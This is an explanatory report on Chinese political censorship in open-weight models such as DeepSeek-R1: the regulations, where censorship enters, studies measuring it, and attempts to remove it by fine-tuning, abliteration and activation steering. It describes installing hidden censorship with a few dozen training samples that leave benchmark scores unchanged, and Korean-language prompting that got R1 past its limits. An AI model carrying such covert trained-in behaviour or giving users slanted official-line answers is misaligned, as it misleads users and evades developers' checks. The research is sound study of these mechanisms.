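# Can fine-tuning remove Chinese political censorship from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1?

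## DeepSeek-R1, China's content rules and where censorship can sit

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes a chain of thought in which it tries out approaches and checks them. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that within days of its release, the model shared first place with models from OpenAI and Google in one ranking of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. By the time *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from the sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

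R1 also declines many questions that are politically sensitive in China, or answers them in the Chinese government's terms. The search company Perplexity, Microsoft and many independent developers have published altered versions to try to stop this, but critics say these versions still repeat official narratives. Judging either side requires knowing whether the censorship is in the model, in the service that DeepSeek runs around it, or in both.

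The alterations are possible because R1 has open weights. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine what it writes. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese models, counts a model as open when anyone may download, use and modify its weights, and so run it outside the developer's app or programming interface. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights under the MIT License, which permits all of this. Someone who runs a downloaded copy sends nothing to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek cannot filter the answers or recall the copy. But the copy keeps the behavior R1 learned in training, so if DeepSeek trained R1 to deflect questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, the copy will deflect them even on a computer with no network connection.

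### What the Chinese rules require

Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires providers and users to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve civic and national virtues. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity and social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. The ban on harming the nation's image has no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of Tiananmen can fall under it.

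Providers are responsible for what their systems generate, as if they had produced the content themselves (Article 9). When they discover illegal output, they must stop it, report it and correct it by means such as "model optimization training" (Article 14). Compliance can therefore involve changing a model's weights as well as filtering its output.

Article 2 applies the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. An American company that hosts R1 for American customers is therefore outside the rules. If a foreign service reaches mainland users and breaks the rules, Article 20 has the internet regulator arrange "technical measures", which in practice means blocking. The Library of Congress (2023) notes in its summary that a programming interface counts as a service,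 as an app does, and that providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must apply to the regulator for a security assessment.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, gives the figures for such an assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and developed from a technical document of February 2024, the version current when R1 came out. DeepSeek helped draft the new standard, along with Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. An appendix lists 31 risks, and the first eight closely follow the political and content bans of Article 4.

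| What assessors check | Minimum size | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | random sample | no more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data after filtering, checked by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to a bank of questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 questions, of which assessors draw 1,000 | at least 90% free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions, of which assessors draw 300 | at least 95% refused |
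| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions, of which assessors draw 300 | no more than 5% refused |

The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model puts out directly, before any other processing, so a provider cannot reach the required 90% by filtering the model's output. The bank of questions that a model should *not* refuse must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses whenever China comes up fails. A model that answers such questions freely risks failing the content test, where harm to the national image counts against it. The safe way to pass both tests is to answer in approved terms. This is an inference from the thresholds, not evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1, but it gives a reason to expect official-line answers as well as refusals from any model built to pass.

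It is uncertain how strictly regulators apply these rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

Neither document covers the publication of weights as such. Every duty in them falls on someone who provides a service. The standard comes closest in a passage on models that run on a user's own device, which requires the provider to add a keyword-based safety module and keep it updated, but this too assumes a provider with a product. The Interim Measures define a provider as someone who offers generative AI through interfaces "and other means", which a regulator might read more broadly. On their plain wording, though, DeepSeek could publish uncensored weights for the world and serve a censored model in China. That would require training and maintaining two models, which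 costs more than publishing the one it already serves.

### Four places where control can enter

A developer can shape a model's political answers through pretraining data, post-training, a system prompt, or a filter on the hosted service. Pretraining and post-training set the weights, so a downloaded model keeps their effects but doesn't include the hosted service's system prompt or filter.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. If a developer removed every account of Tiananmen from that collection, the model would lack the facts rather than withhold them. An outsider would see vague or wrong answers and a chain of thought with no sign of anything held back, and rewording the question would not help. Fine-tuning would have to supply the missing facts. If the accounts were present but outnumbered by state media, the model would produce official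 phrasing even if no one intended it.

Outsiders cannot check which of these applies to R1. DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and potential copyright infringement, and reviews its data for biases that would affect the model's "values". Politics is not on the list, though the 5% limit in the Chinese standard would cover it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data or which sources it used most. Little is public beyond the fact that the base model was trained on web pages and e-books. R1's behaviour offers only weak clues. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 took a more China-oriented view in Chinese than in English on questions such as who will win the AI race. Chinese-language web text could explain that, but so could later training, and the comparison used only a few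 handwritten questions.

DeepSeek most plainly had the means to censor the model during post-training. The company started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and first taught it to reason by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. It then fine-tuned the model on both reasoning and general examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a "safety reward model" used in that last round, a second network that scores answers. DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines. It scored the entire response for harmlessness, including the chain of thought. Whoever writes the guidelines decides what counts as unsafe, so the same method could penalise a recipe for explosives or a paragraph on Xinjiang.

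Censorship from this stage appears as refusals or stock phrases in the output of a downloaded copy run without added instructions. Sometimes the rule itself appears in the chain of thought. Willison (2025) reproduces a line that the journalist Jon Keegan saw R1 write: "I can't reference external reports critical of China." An instruction hidden on a server could produce the same words, so the line is evidence about the weights only if the tester controls the whole input.

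Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that fine-tuning writes new habits and avoidances into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than putting a lid on an otherwise neutral model, as people often imagine. There is no separate censorship component to delete. Further training can change the habits, but it may change other things too, so developers have to test for that. Training can also strengthen censorship. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules*, reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of R1 intended to avoid politically sensitive content more reliably.

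A system prompt is text that an operator places ahead of the user's message, usually out of sight. Operators can use it to instruct a model to avoid a topic or follow local law. An outsider would see this censorship change or disappear with the prompt, and would get different answers from two services running identical weights. Anyone who downloads the model writes their own prompt or leaves it blank, so their copy has no censorship of this kind to remove.

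The filter on DeepSeek's hosted service is the best documented of the four because *DeepSeek-R1* includes its instructions. After each exchange, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards. One, headed "Local Policies", requires compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Another forbids teaching people how to get around network restrictions. The system then retracts the exchange or leaves it in place, depending on V3's verdict. Because this review happens after R1 has written its answer, a user may see a full reply appear and then vanish. Downloaded copies of the model don't retract answers this way.

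On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, DeepSeek measured a safety score of 89.3% for R1 with such a filter and 35.0% without it. Much of the weakness involved copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, so the gap does not measure political censorship, but it shows how little a test of the app may reveal about the weights. Testing R1 on another company's servers only partly solves this problem, because DeepSeek advises everyone who hosts the model to add a similar filter, with standards of their own choosing.

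DeepSeek has since built the distinction into its release process. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a policy the company published on 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for hosted and open-weight releases. Before releasing weights, DeepSeek will test the model with the server-side safeguards off, because downloads do not include them. It sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open and closed rivals, and models in the upper two tiers need the consent of an internal ethics committee before their weights are released. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that the policy treats safety from training and external guardrails as separate, complementary layers. The policy addresses cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not political content, so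 it does not indicate whether future open models will be more or less censored than R1.

### Refusals and official-line answers

In a refusal, the model says it cannot discuss the matter or suggests another subject. An official-line answer addresses the question but repeats or favours the Chinese government's position. Readers recognise a refusal at once, but those who do not already know the subject may have no reason to doubt an official-line answer.

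The two need to be counted separately because a change to the weights can raise one and lower the other. In a hypothetical example, a tester asks a model 100 sensitive questions, fine-tunes it, and asks the same questions again.

| Invented figures | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85 | 2 |
| Official-line answers | 10 | 60 |
| Other answers | 5 | 38 |

A developer who counts refusals reports that censorship has fallen from 85% to 2%, while a critic who counts official-line answers reports that propaganda has risen sixfold. Both counts are correct. Readers do get more than they did, since the number of questions answered without the official line rose from 5 to 38. But among the questions the model answered, the share of answers giving the official line fell only from 67% (10 of 15) to 61% (60 of 98). By this measure, the fine-tuning removed nearly all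 the refusals but barely changed the slant of the answers.

Official-line answers are also harder to count than refusals. A simple search for stock phrases catches most refusals, but identifying an official-line answer takes a human or machine judge with a view of what a fair answer would contain. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, separates outright refusals from template-like responses that are positive about China and don't answer the question. Because these responses discuss the topic but avoid the question, one tester will count them as refusals and another as the official line, and their figures for the same model will differ.

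## Tests of unmodified models: is the censorship in the weights?

Much of the censorship is in the weights. A downloaded copy of the full R1 model, running without any DeepSeek server, still deflects questions about Chinese politics or recites the official position. How often it does so depends on the questions, their language, and what the tester counts as censorship. Smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs hardly do it.

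### The app and the downloaded model

Early reports came from people using DeepSeek's app and website. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, described asking R1 there about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. R1 began writing about the massacre, and then the service replaced the text with a stock apology. Asked about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang, R1 wrote several paragraphs on human rights violations before the same thing happened.

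Meyer then ran a distilled version of R1 on a laptop, because the full model is too large for one. DeepSeek made the distilled version by training a smaller existing model on R1's outputs. The distilled version answered both questions. It also provided information about China's president, Xi Jinping, but did not answer when asked whether Xi had done anything bad. It did answer the same question about Donald Trump. The laptop test removed DeepSeek's filter but also used a different model, so the answers are weak evidence about the weights of R1 itself.

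*R1dacted* studied the full model outside the app. One example is a request to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, which is nearly the same question Meyer asked. The downloadable R1 refused immediately, with an empty chain of thought, whereas the app's copy had started to answer. Model output is partly random, so the same question can get both responses, and DeepSeek's app may also add its own instructions. Whatever the cause, single examples can't show how often R1 refuses.

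The same study found that official chat websites censor many prompts that the downloadable models answer. The gap was especially wide for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Run locally, QwQ clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts, while Alibaba's website was much stricter, so most of QwQ's refusals come from the service. R1 censored all 10,030 prompts, but the researchers had selected them because R1 censored them, so this result doesn't measure how often R1 censors sensitive prompts in general.

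### How often R1 censors

The best-known figure for R1 is that it avoids answering 85% of politically sensitive prompts. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models, published the figure soon after the model's release. It was still circulating in August 2026, when Prokerala's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) carried an agency summary of an East Asia Forum article, which said R1 "refused or deflected" roughly that share.

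A figure like that means little without results from a non-Chinese model on the same prompts. *R1dacted* looked for existing collections of prompts on sensitive Chinese topics and found one, with 1,156 prompts. R1 censored a large share of them, but o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, also refused about 83%. Many of the prompts were harmful requests in a Chinese setting, which most companies train their models to refuse. A high refusal rate on a collection like this therefore doesn't separate political censorship from ordinary safety training.

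The researchers therefore built their own collection of questions, starting from 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, an independent media organisation, had archived. From these they drew 96 categories of sensitive topic. They gathered questions from Reddit and Twitter, had GPT-4o write more, and discarded any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe and any that R1 did not censor. R1's 100% censorship rate in English therefore results from the selection. The collection is more useful for showing what form the censorship takes. Template-like answers favourable to China made up 97.3% of the responses, and explicit refusals made up 2.7%. In both kinds, R1 skipped its chain of thought.

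To measure how often R1 censors, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of 96 categories (2,880 in all) and did not screen them by R1's response. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962, which ended in famine. The categories were all topics that Chinese censors were already suppressing, so these rates don't apply to questions about China in general.

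The researchers saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate the archived articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, although direct questions about the same subjects triggered it.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found a far lower rate of suppression using the same archive. The researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics as a social issue in China. Twelve requests (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 cases (11%), the chain of thought mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the prompt's keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the Maui wildfires. Suppression was most common for questions about legal institutions, politics and history, while R1 answered those about technology and the environment.

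Together these make up 13%, whereas *R1dacted* found near-total censorship. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study tested distilled models with stricter moderation, but its high rates came from the full R1, and the distilled models censored almost nothing. The studies' different definitions of censorship explain more of the gap. An answer that recites the official position on Taiwan passes a keyword test because it uses the word "Taiwan", but *R1dacted* would count it as censored, so the 13% is best read as a count of the most blatant cases. The prompts also differed, and a model can satisfy a request for comment with generalities more easily than it can a pointed question.

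Qiu and colleagues also tried to measure what R1 leaves out of the answers it does give. They fed each chain of thought to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Compared with V3's replies, R1's answers less often contained words such as "government", "data" and "transparency". On broad themes, they more often contained words common in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, such as "innovation" and "enhance". This comparison is weak because R1 writes its reasoning and answer in one continuous run, so V3's reply is another model's response to a different prompt. Several of the most common "missing" words, including "review", "suggestion" and "improve", are ones V3 would use if it treated the reasoning as a draft to critique.

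The study also cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of the service, because the researchers used DeepSeek's own API. The error message, "Content Exists Risk", came from the API, but the 72 evasive answers could have come from either the weights or the service.

### The same prompts on related models

*R1dacted* gives more information about the origin of the censorship, because it also tested its 10,030 prompts on other models and tested translations of them on R1.

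| Model and language | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 13.4% |
| QwQ-32B, English | 0.1% (clear refusals only) |
| Six models distilled from R1, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

Some drop from 100% is expected when researchers choose prompts based on one model's behaviour and then test them elsewhere. But the rate barely fell for the Chinese translations, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop in Korean and Farsi. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's training may have emphasised those languages less.

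The low rates for the distilled models were surprising, given that DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 samples. Most of the few censored answers concerned Tiananmen. The researchers thought it plausible that the training data included a few censored samples, so they tested how many it would take to make a model censor its answers. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these, the model censored 95.5% of its answers to 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% when the researchers replaced the ten answers with the same fixed refusal.

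The behavior also spread to other Chinese topics, and the model began to skip its reasoning on some questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change. A small amount of post-training can evidently install political censorship in a model. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek used this method, but it answers the objection that such broad censorship would need a vast effort or purged training data.

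A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused sensitive questions or gave whitewashed answers. CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a question about China with a similar one about something else. DeepSeek V4 Flash denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and the new model said there was. CTGT had designed its model around financial reasoning. If the training examples contained little Chinese politics, there was little censorship to copy, which would fit the Taiwan experiment. But CTGT tested only one pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

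### Government and industry benchmarks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI testing body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures how closely AI models' answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. It published its first results in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and the later DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models. The censorship test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

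The score is the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answer agrees with. If testers listed four talking points for a question, an answer that agreed with one would score 25%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models scored 2 to 3%. NIST said that, overall, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American ones.

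These figures are not directly comparable with Promptfoo's much higher 85%, because they measure agreement with official talking points. A flat refusal agrees with none, so a model could refuse every question and score close to zero. The test also depends on a US agency's list of what counts as misleading, and the US commerce secretary introduced the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The gap between Chinese and English answers is less affected by the choice of standard, since CAISI used the same one for both.

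In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its questions and talking points since testing V3.1, so the difference between V3.1's 12% and Kimi's 26% does not show that Kimi is twice as censored.

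CAISI's 2026 evaluations don't continue the series. Its May page on DeepSeek V4 Pro reports tests of cyber skills, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but gives no censorship score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds security and safeguards but leaves out political content. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the July report on Moonshot's model, covers only cyberattacks. This is a pity, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers, which would have kept the companies' filters out of a censorship test.

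On 28 September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. The benchmark captures both refusals and repetition of the official line, and by that measure Chinese models were still heavily censored more than a year and a half after R1's release.

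Some models also repeat the official Chinese line when asked about other countries, which tests limited to Tiananmen and Taiwan would miss. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), covers questions about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities outside China. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country in question. The topic triggered the switch, regardless of that country's relations with China.

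### Does the language matter?

Several tests found more censorship in Chinese than in English. CAISI's scores are much higher in Chinese, and the CEIAS study found that significant use of CCP framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin on the topics where it was most common. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in both languages and found that 15 took measurably different positions depending on the language. Chinese models scored lowest, but some non-Chinese models also changed their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored only 7 out of 10 in each language, so a low score on this test doesn't prove Chinese censorship.

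*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, reports almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin from a test of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts. One possible reason is that chatbots come with filters, which can block a topic in any language, whereas the learned behavior in a model's weights depends on the languages of its training examples. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* also describes an exception within a single model, Qwen, which discussed China's management of public opinion more openly in Chinese and Danish than in English, though the test covered only one question.

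For anyone modifying R1, the practical consequence is that an English-only test can make a model look cleaner than it is in Chinese.

### Answers that break the pattern

R1 can also criticise China's leaders, which it could hardly do if DeepSeek had stripped all trace of such criticism from the training data. Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) records conversations in Korean about Xi, Xinjiang, a possible invasion of Taiwan and the collapse of the party. The writer was testing whether ordinary language, with no programming tricks, could get R1 past its limits, so the conversations don't show how R1 treats a plain question. They were also in a language in which *R1dacted* found less censorship.

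Other Chinese models need less prompting to answer politically sensitive questions. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, quotes GLM-5.3 Flash answering "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Censorship in the weights varies between Chinese developers, so a result for R1 does not necessarily hold for other developers' models.

### Data, post-training and intent

R1's refusals and stock answers more likely come from post-training than from pretraining data. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained from the same base model, so they share the same pretraining, yet V3 censored only 13% of the prompts that R1 censored. Choosing prompts by R1's behaviour exaggerates that difference, but R1's rates on the 2,880 unscreened questions suggest that most of it is real. Its cause must therefore have come after pretraining. The empty chain of thought is also consistent with this,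 because R1 normally reasons before answering, and lacking the facts would not obviously make it stop. The facts also appear in the answers that DeepSeek's app erased and in the Korean conversations.

The slant of R1's longer answers is harder to trace. It could come from state media in the pretraining data or from later training, and the higher rates in Chinese fit either explanation. It could also come from other chatbots' text. Stanford CRFM reproduces DeepSeek's acknowledgement that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Answers from censored Chinese chatbots could have entered the data the same way, without anyone at DeepSeek choosing to include them.

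Outsiders could help show whether the censorship comes from pretraining data or post-training by testing DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose weights are also public. This model has had no post-training, so if it continues a neutral sentence about Tiananmen or Xinjiang with the Chinese government's wording, that wording came from its pretraining data. The test would be awkward because a base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions.

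Testing R1's outputs can't show what DeepSeek intended. DeepSeek may have written political rules into its training, reused answers from an earlier censored model, or labelled examples with Chinese regulators in mind and got more censorship than it wanted. The law alone doesn't show which happened, because Alibaba faces the same rules and its downloadable QwQ seldom refused. The 106,000 labelled prompts behind R1's safety training would be much better evidence, but DeepSeek has not released them.

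## Attempts to remove the censorship and their makers' results

If post-training gave R1 most of its refusals, further training should be able to remove them. Perplexity tried this in February 2025 and Microsoft in April, and both reported success. In autumn 2026, three more companies reported large drops in censorship in Alibaba's Qwen models. These results are good evidence that developers can remove refusals, but weaker evidence that they can remove answers that repeat the Chinese government's official line, because most of the companies tested mainly whether a model answered, and all of them evaluated their own models.

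### R1-1776

To make R1 1776, its version of DeepSeek-R1, Perplexity used human experts who identified about 300 topics that China censors, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier to recognise text about those topics and used it to pick out 40,000 prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* adds that these prompts came from users and had previously triggered censored responses. Perplexity collected factual answers with chains of thought and fine-tuned R1 on them. Including the reasoning probably mattered, because R1 tends to skip its chain of thought on these topics and might have kept doing so if trained on answers alone.

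Perplexity said finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the biggest challenges, but The Decoder notes that the company did not disclose where it got them. This is a serious gap because if the answers came from another chatbot, for example, R1-1776 would have learned that chatbot's slant and mistakes.

Perplexity tested R1-1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. According to *R1 1776*, the model card published with the weights, human annotators and language models judged how likely a model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" answer. "Overly sanitized" could include some answers that repeat the official line, but Perplexity does not define the term in the card or distinguish it from evasion. Perplexity also does not state whether any test questions fell outside the 300 topics used in training. If none did, the test cannot show how R1-1776 handles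 sensitive subjects outside those topics.

Perplexity found R1-1776 "on par" with R1 on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks and concluded that the fine-tuning had not affected its core reasoning. Microsoft later found an exception and also reported how often R1-1776 answers.

### MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft used far more data, fine-tuning R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples, developed in-house, on topics where people had reported bias. It added 110,000 safety and refusal examples from Tulu 3, a public training collection, so that the model would learn to answer political questions and decline dangerous ones in the same round of training.

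Microsoft assembled about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had blocked. Microsoft's own model, MAI-DS-R1, answered 99.3% of them, and Perplexity's R1-1776 did equally well. (The model card has "blocked 99.3%", evidently a mistake for "unblocked".) Microsoft also scored each answer from 0 to 4 for "satisfaction". MAI-DS-R1 scored higher than R1-1776 on this measure, which Microsoft attributed to more relevant responses.

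Satisfaction here measures whether an answer addresses the question, not whether it is true or balanced, so an answer that repeats the Chinese government's line can count as unblocked and score well. The 99.3% therefore shows that both companies had almost eliminated refusals on these topics, but it gives little indication of how many answers still followed that line. Microsoft warns that the model may retain biases from R1 and its training data.

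Microsoft rated its model level with R1 and slightly ahead of R1-1776 on general knowledge and reasoning. The largest difference was on Chinese-language school mathematics problems, where R1-1776 showed "a significant regression". Microsoft had an interest in finding fault with a rival, but the result is plausible because Perplexity's overall comparison could have hidden worse performance in one language.

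Outsiders can test both models because the weights are public, but they cannot repeat the training. Perplexity has not released its 40,000 prompts and answers, and Microsoft has not released its 350,000 examples. Neither company has published enough of its method to show which part of the training removed the refusals.

It is unclear whether any company still hosts R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1. OpenRouter's *R1 1776* (2025), a listing on a model marketplace, was still online in June 2026, but that does not prove that a provider is running the model. Hugging Face showed no hosting provider for MAI-DS-R1 in October 2025 and only 284 downloads in the previous month. Anyone who wants to use it may need hardware that can run a model with 671 billion weights.

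### Editing the weights without new answers

Some developers use abliteration, which changes a model's weights without training it on better answers. When a model is about to refuse, the numbers it computes internally shift in a characteristic way, and abliteration suppresses that shift. Hobbyists and companies have posted many abliterated models on Hugging Face.

In 2024, before R1's release, Hugging Face's *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* tested models with questions about the Tiananmen massacre and, for comparison, the Los Angeles riots. Pairing questions like this helps to distinguish political censorship from general caution about violence.

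Abliteration targets refusals, but nearly all the censored R1 responses in *R1dacted* were template-like answers, not explicit refusals. It could therefore leave those answers unchanged, unless the model produces them and refusals through the same internal signal.

Cyberey and Evans, in *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), found a "refusal-compliance vector", a direction in a model's internal activity that they could use to make it refuse more or less often. In small models distilled from R1, they found another direction linked to skipping the chain of thought. Pushing the models the opposite way restored the reasoning and reduced the censorship. This fits the empty chains of thought in R1's censored answers, but the result may not carry over to the full R1, which is many times larger.

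Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that compresses AI models, combined removing R1's censorship with shrinking the model. The smaller model is cheaper to run, but compression also alters the weights, so the cause of any change in its answers is harder to identify. The company has since applied the idea to one of Alibaba's models. It promises that the result, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*, gives "balanced, objective answers" on sensitive Chinese topics and behaves as before on everything else.

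### Why removal can work

An edit that adds no facts can help only if the model already has them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives evidence that Chinese models often do. The Qwen3 models in the study frequently made false statements about subjects such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and the Tiananmen protests. They also occasionally answered correctly, which would be unlikely if they lacked the facts. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, none of which taught Chinese history, made true answers more common. Some of the paper's methods also worked on R1, but none removed every false answer.

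This helps explain how fairly little training could change so many of R1's responses. If R1 had learned much of modern Chinese history in pretraining, Perplexity did not have to teach it that history in 40,000 examples. But Perplexity's examples both supplied facts and showed the model that it could answer, so it is unclear from R1-1776 alone which mattered more.

### The Qwen results of autumn 2026

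By autumn 2026, developers were trying to remove censorship from newer models, and their tests gave clearer before-and-after figures than Perplexity's. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net, 2026) covers two of these projects.

Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B. Hirundo used "behavioral unlearning", extra training intended to remove one behaviour from a model while keeping its other abilities. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a post on Hirundo's blog, describes how the company applied this method to Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, after it had already modified Qwen3.6, a general model. Nous Research fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to make Arete-27B (*Introducing Arete-27B*, Nous Research, 2026).

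| Maker and original model | What the maker counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic, Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Censored or CCP-aligned answers on Hirundo's own benchmark | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Answers with censorship, bias or propaganda on the same benchmark | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Nous Research, Qwen3.8-27B | Official-line answers to 803 prompts in English | 22% | 0.9% |

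Interpretic and Nous Research started from the same model, yet one measured a starting figure of 86.7% and the other 22%. They used different questions in different languages, and only Interpretic's measure could count a plain refusal, so the starting figures can't be used to judge which company had the harder job.

Interpretic's result is the most dramatic and the hardest to check. It took its questions from a study in *PNAS Nexus* rather than writing a test to suit its own product. Censored answers fell from 98 to 4. But anoni.net reports that Interpretic did not identify the language model that graded the answers or say whether a person had checked any of them. Interpretic described its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and provided no paper or code. It tested political questions only in Chinese, and cautioned that substantive answers are not necessarily correct.

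Hirundo's benchmark, CCPC-500, has 500 questions and combines censorship, bias and propaganda in one score. This is broader than counting refusals, but the score does not show whether the remaining 4.0% are refusals or answers that follow the official line. Because Hirundo both wrote the benchmark and sells the treatment, Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, advises readers to take the research "with a grain of salt". As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of either company's figures.

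Nous Research did the most to measure official-line answers. Its 803 prompts cover seven areas, including democracy, surveillance, free expression and the environment. For each prompt, it took two to four facts from a source article, along with the language the Chinese government uses on the subject. Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, judged the answers without being told which model had written them. Grok could mark an answer as propaganda only by quoting the phrase that adopted the official line. Answers that quoted the government's view to identify it as the government's did not count. Nous Research had first graded 25 prompts by hand and revised the instructions three times where Grok's grades differed from the human ones.

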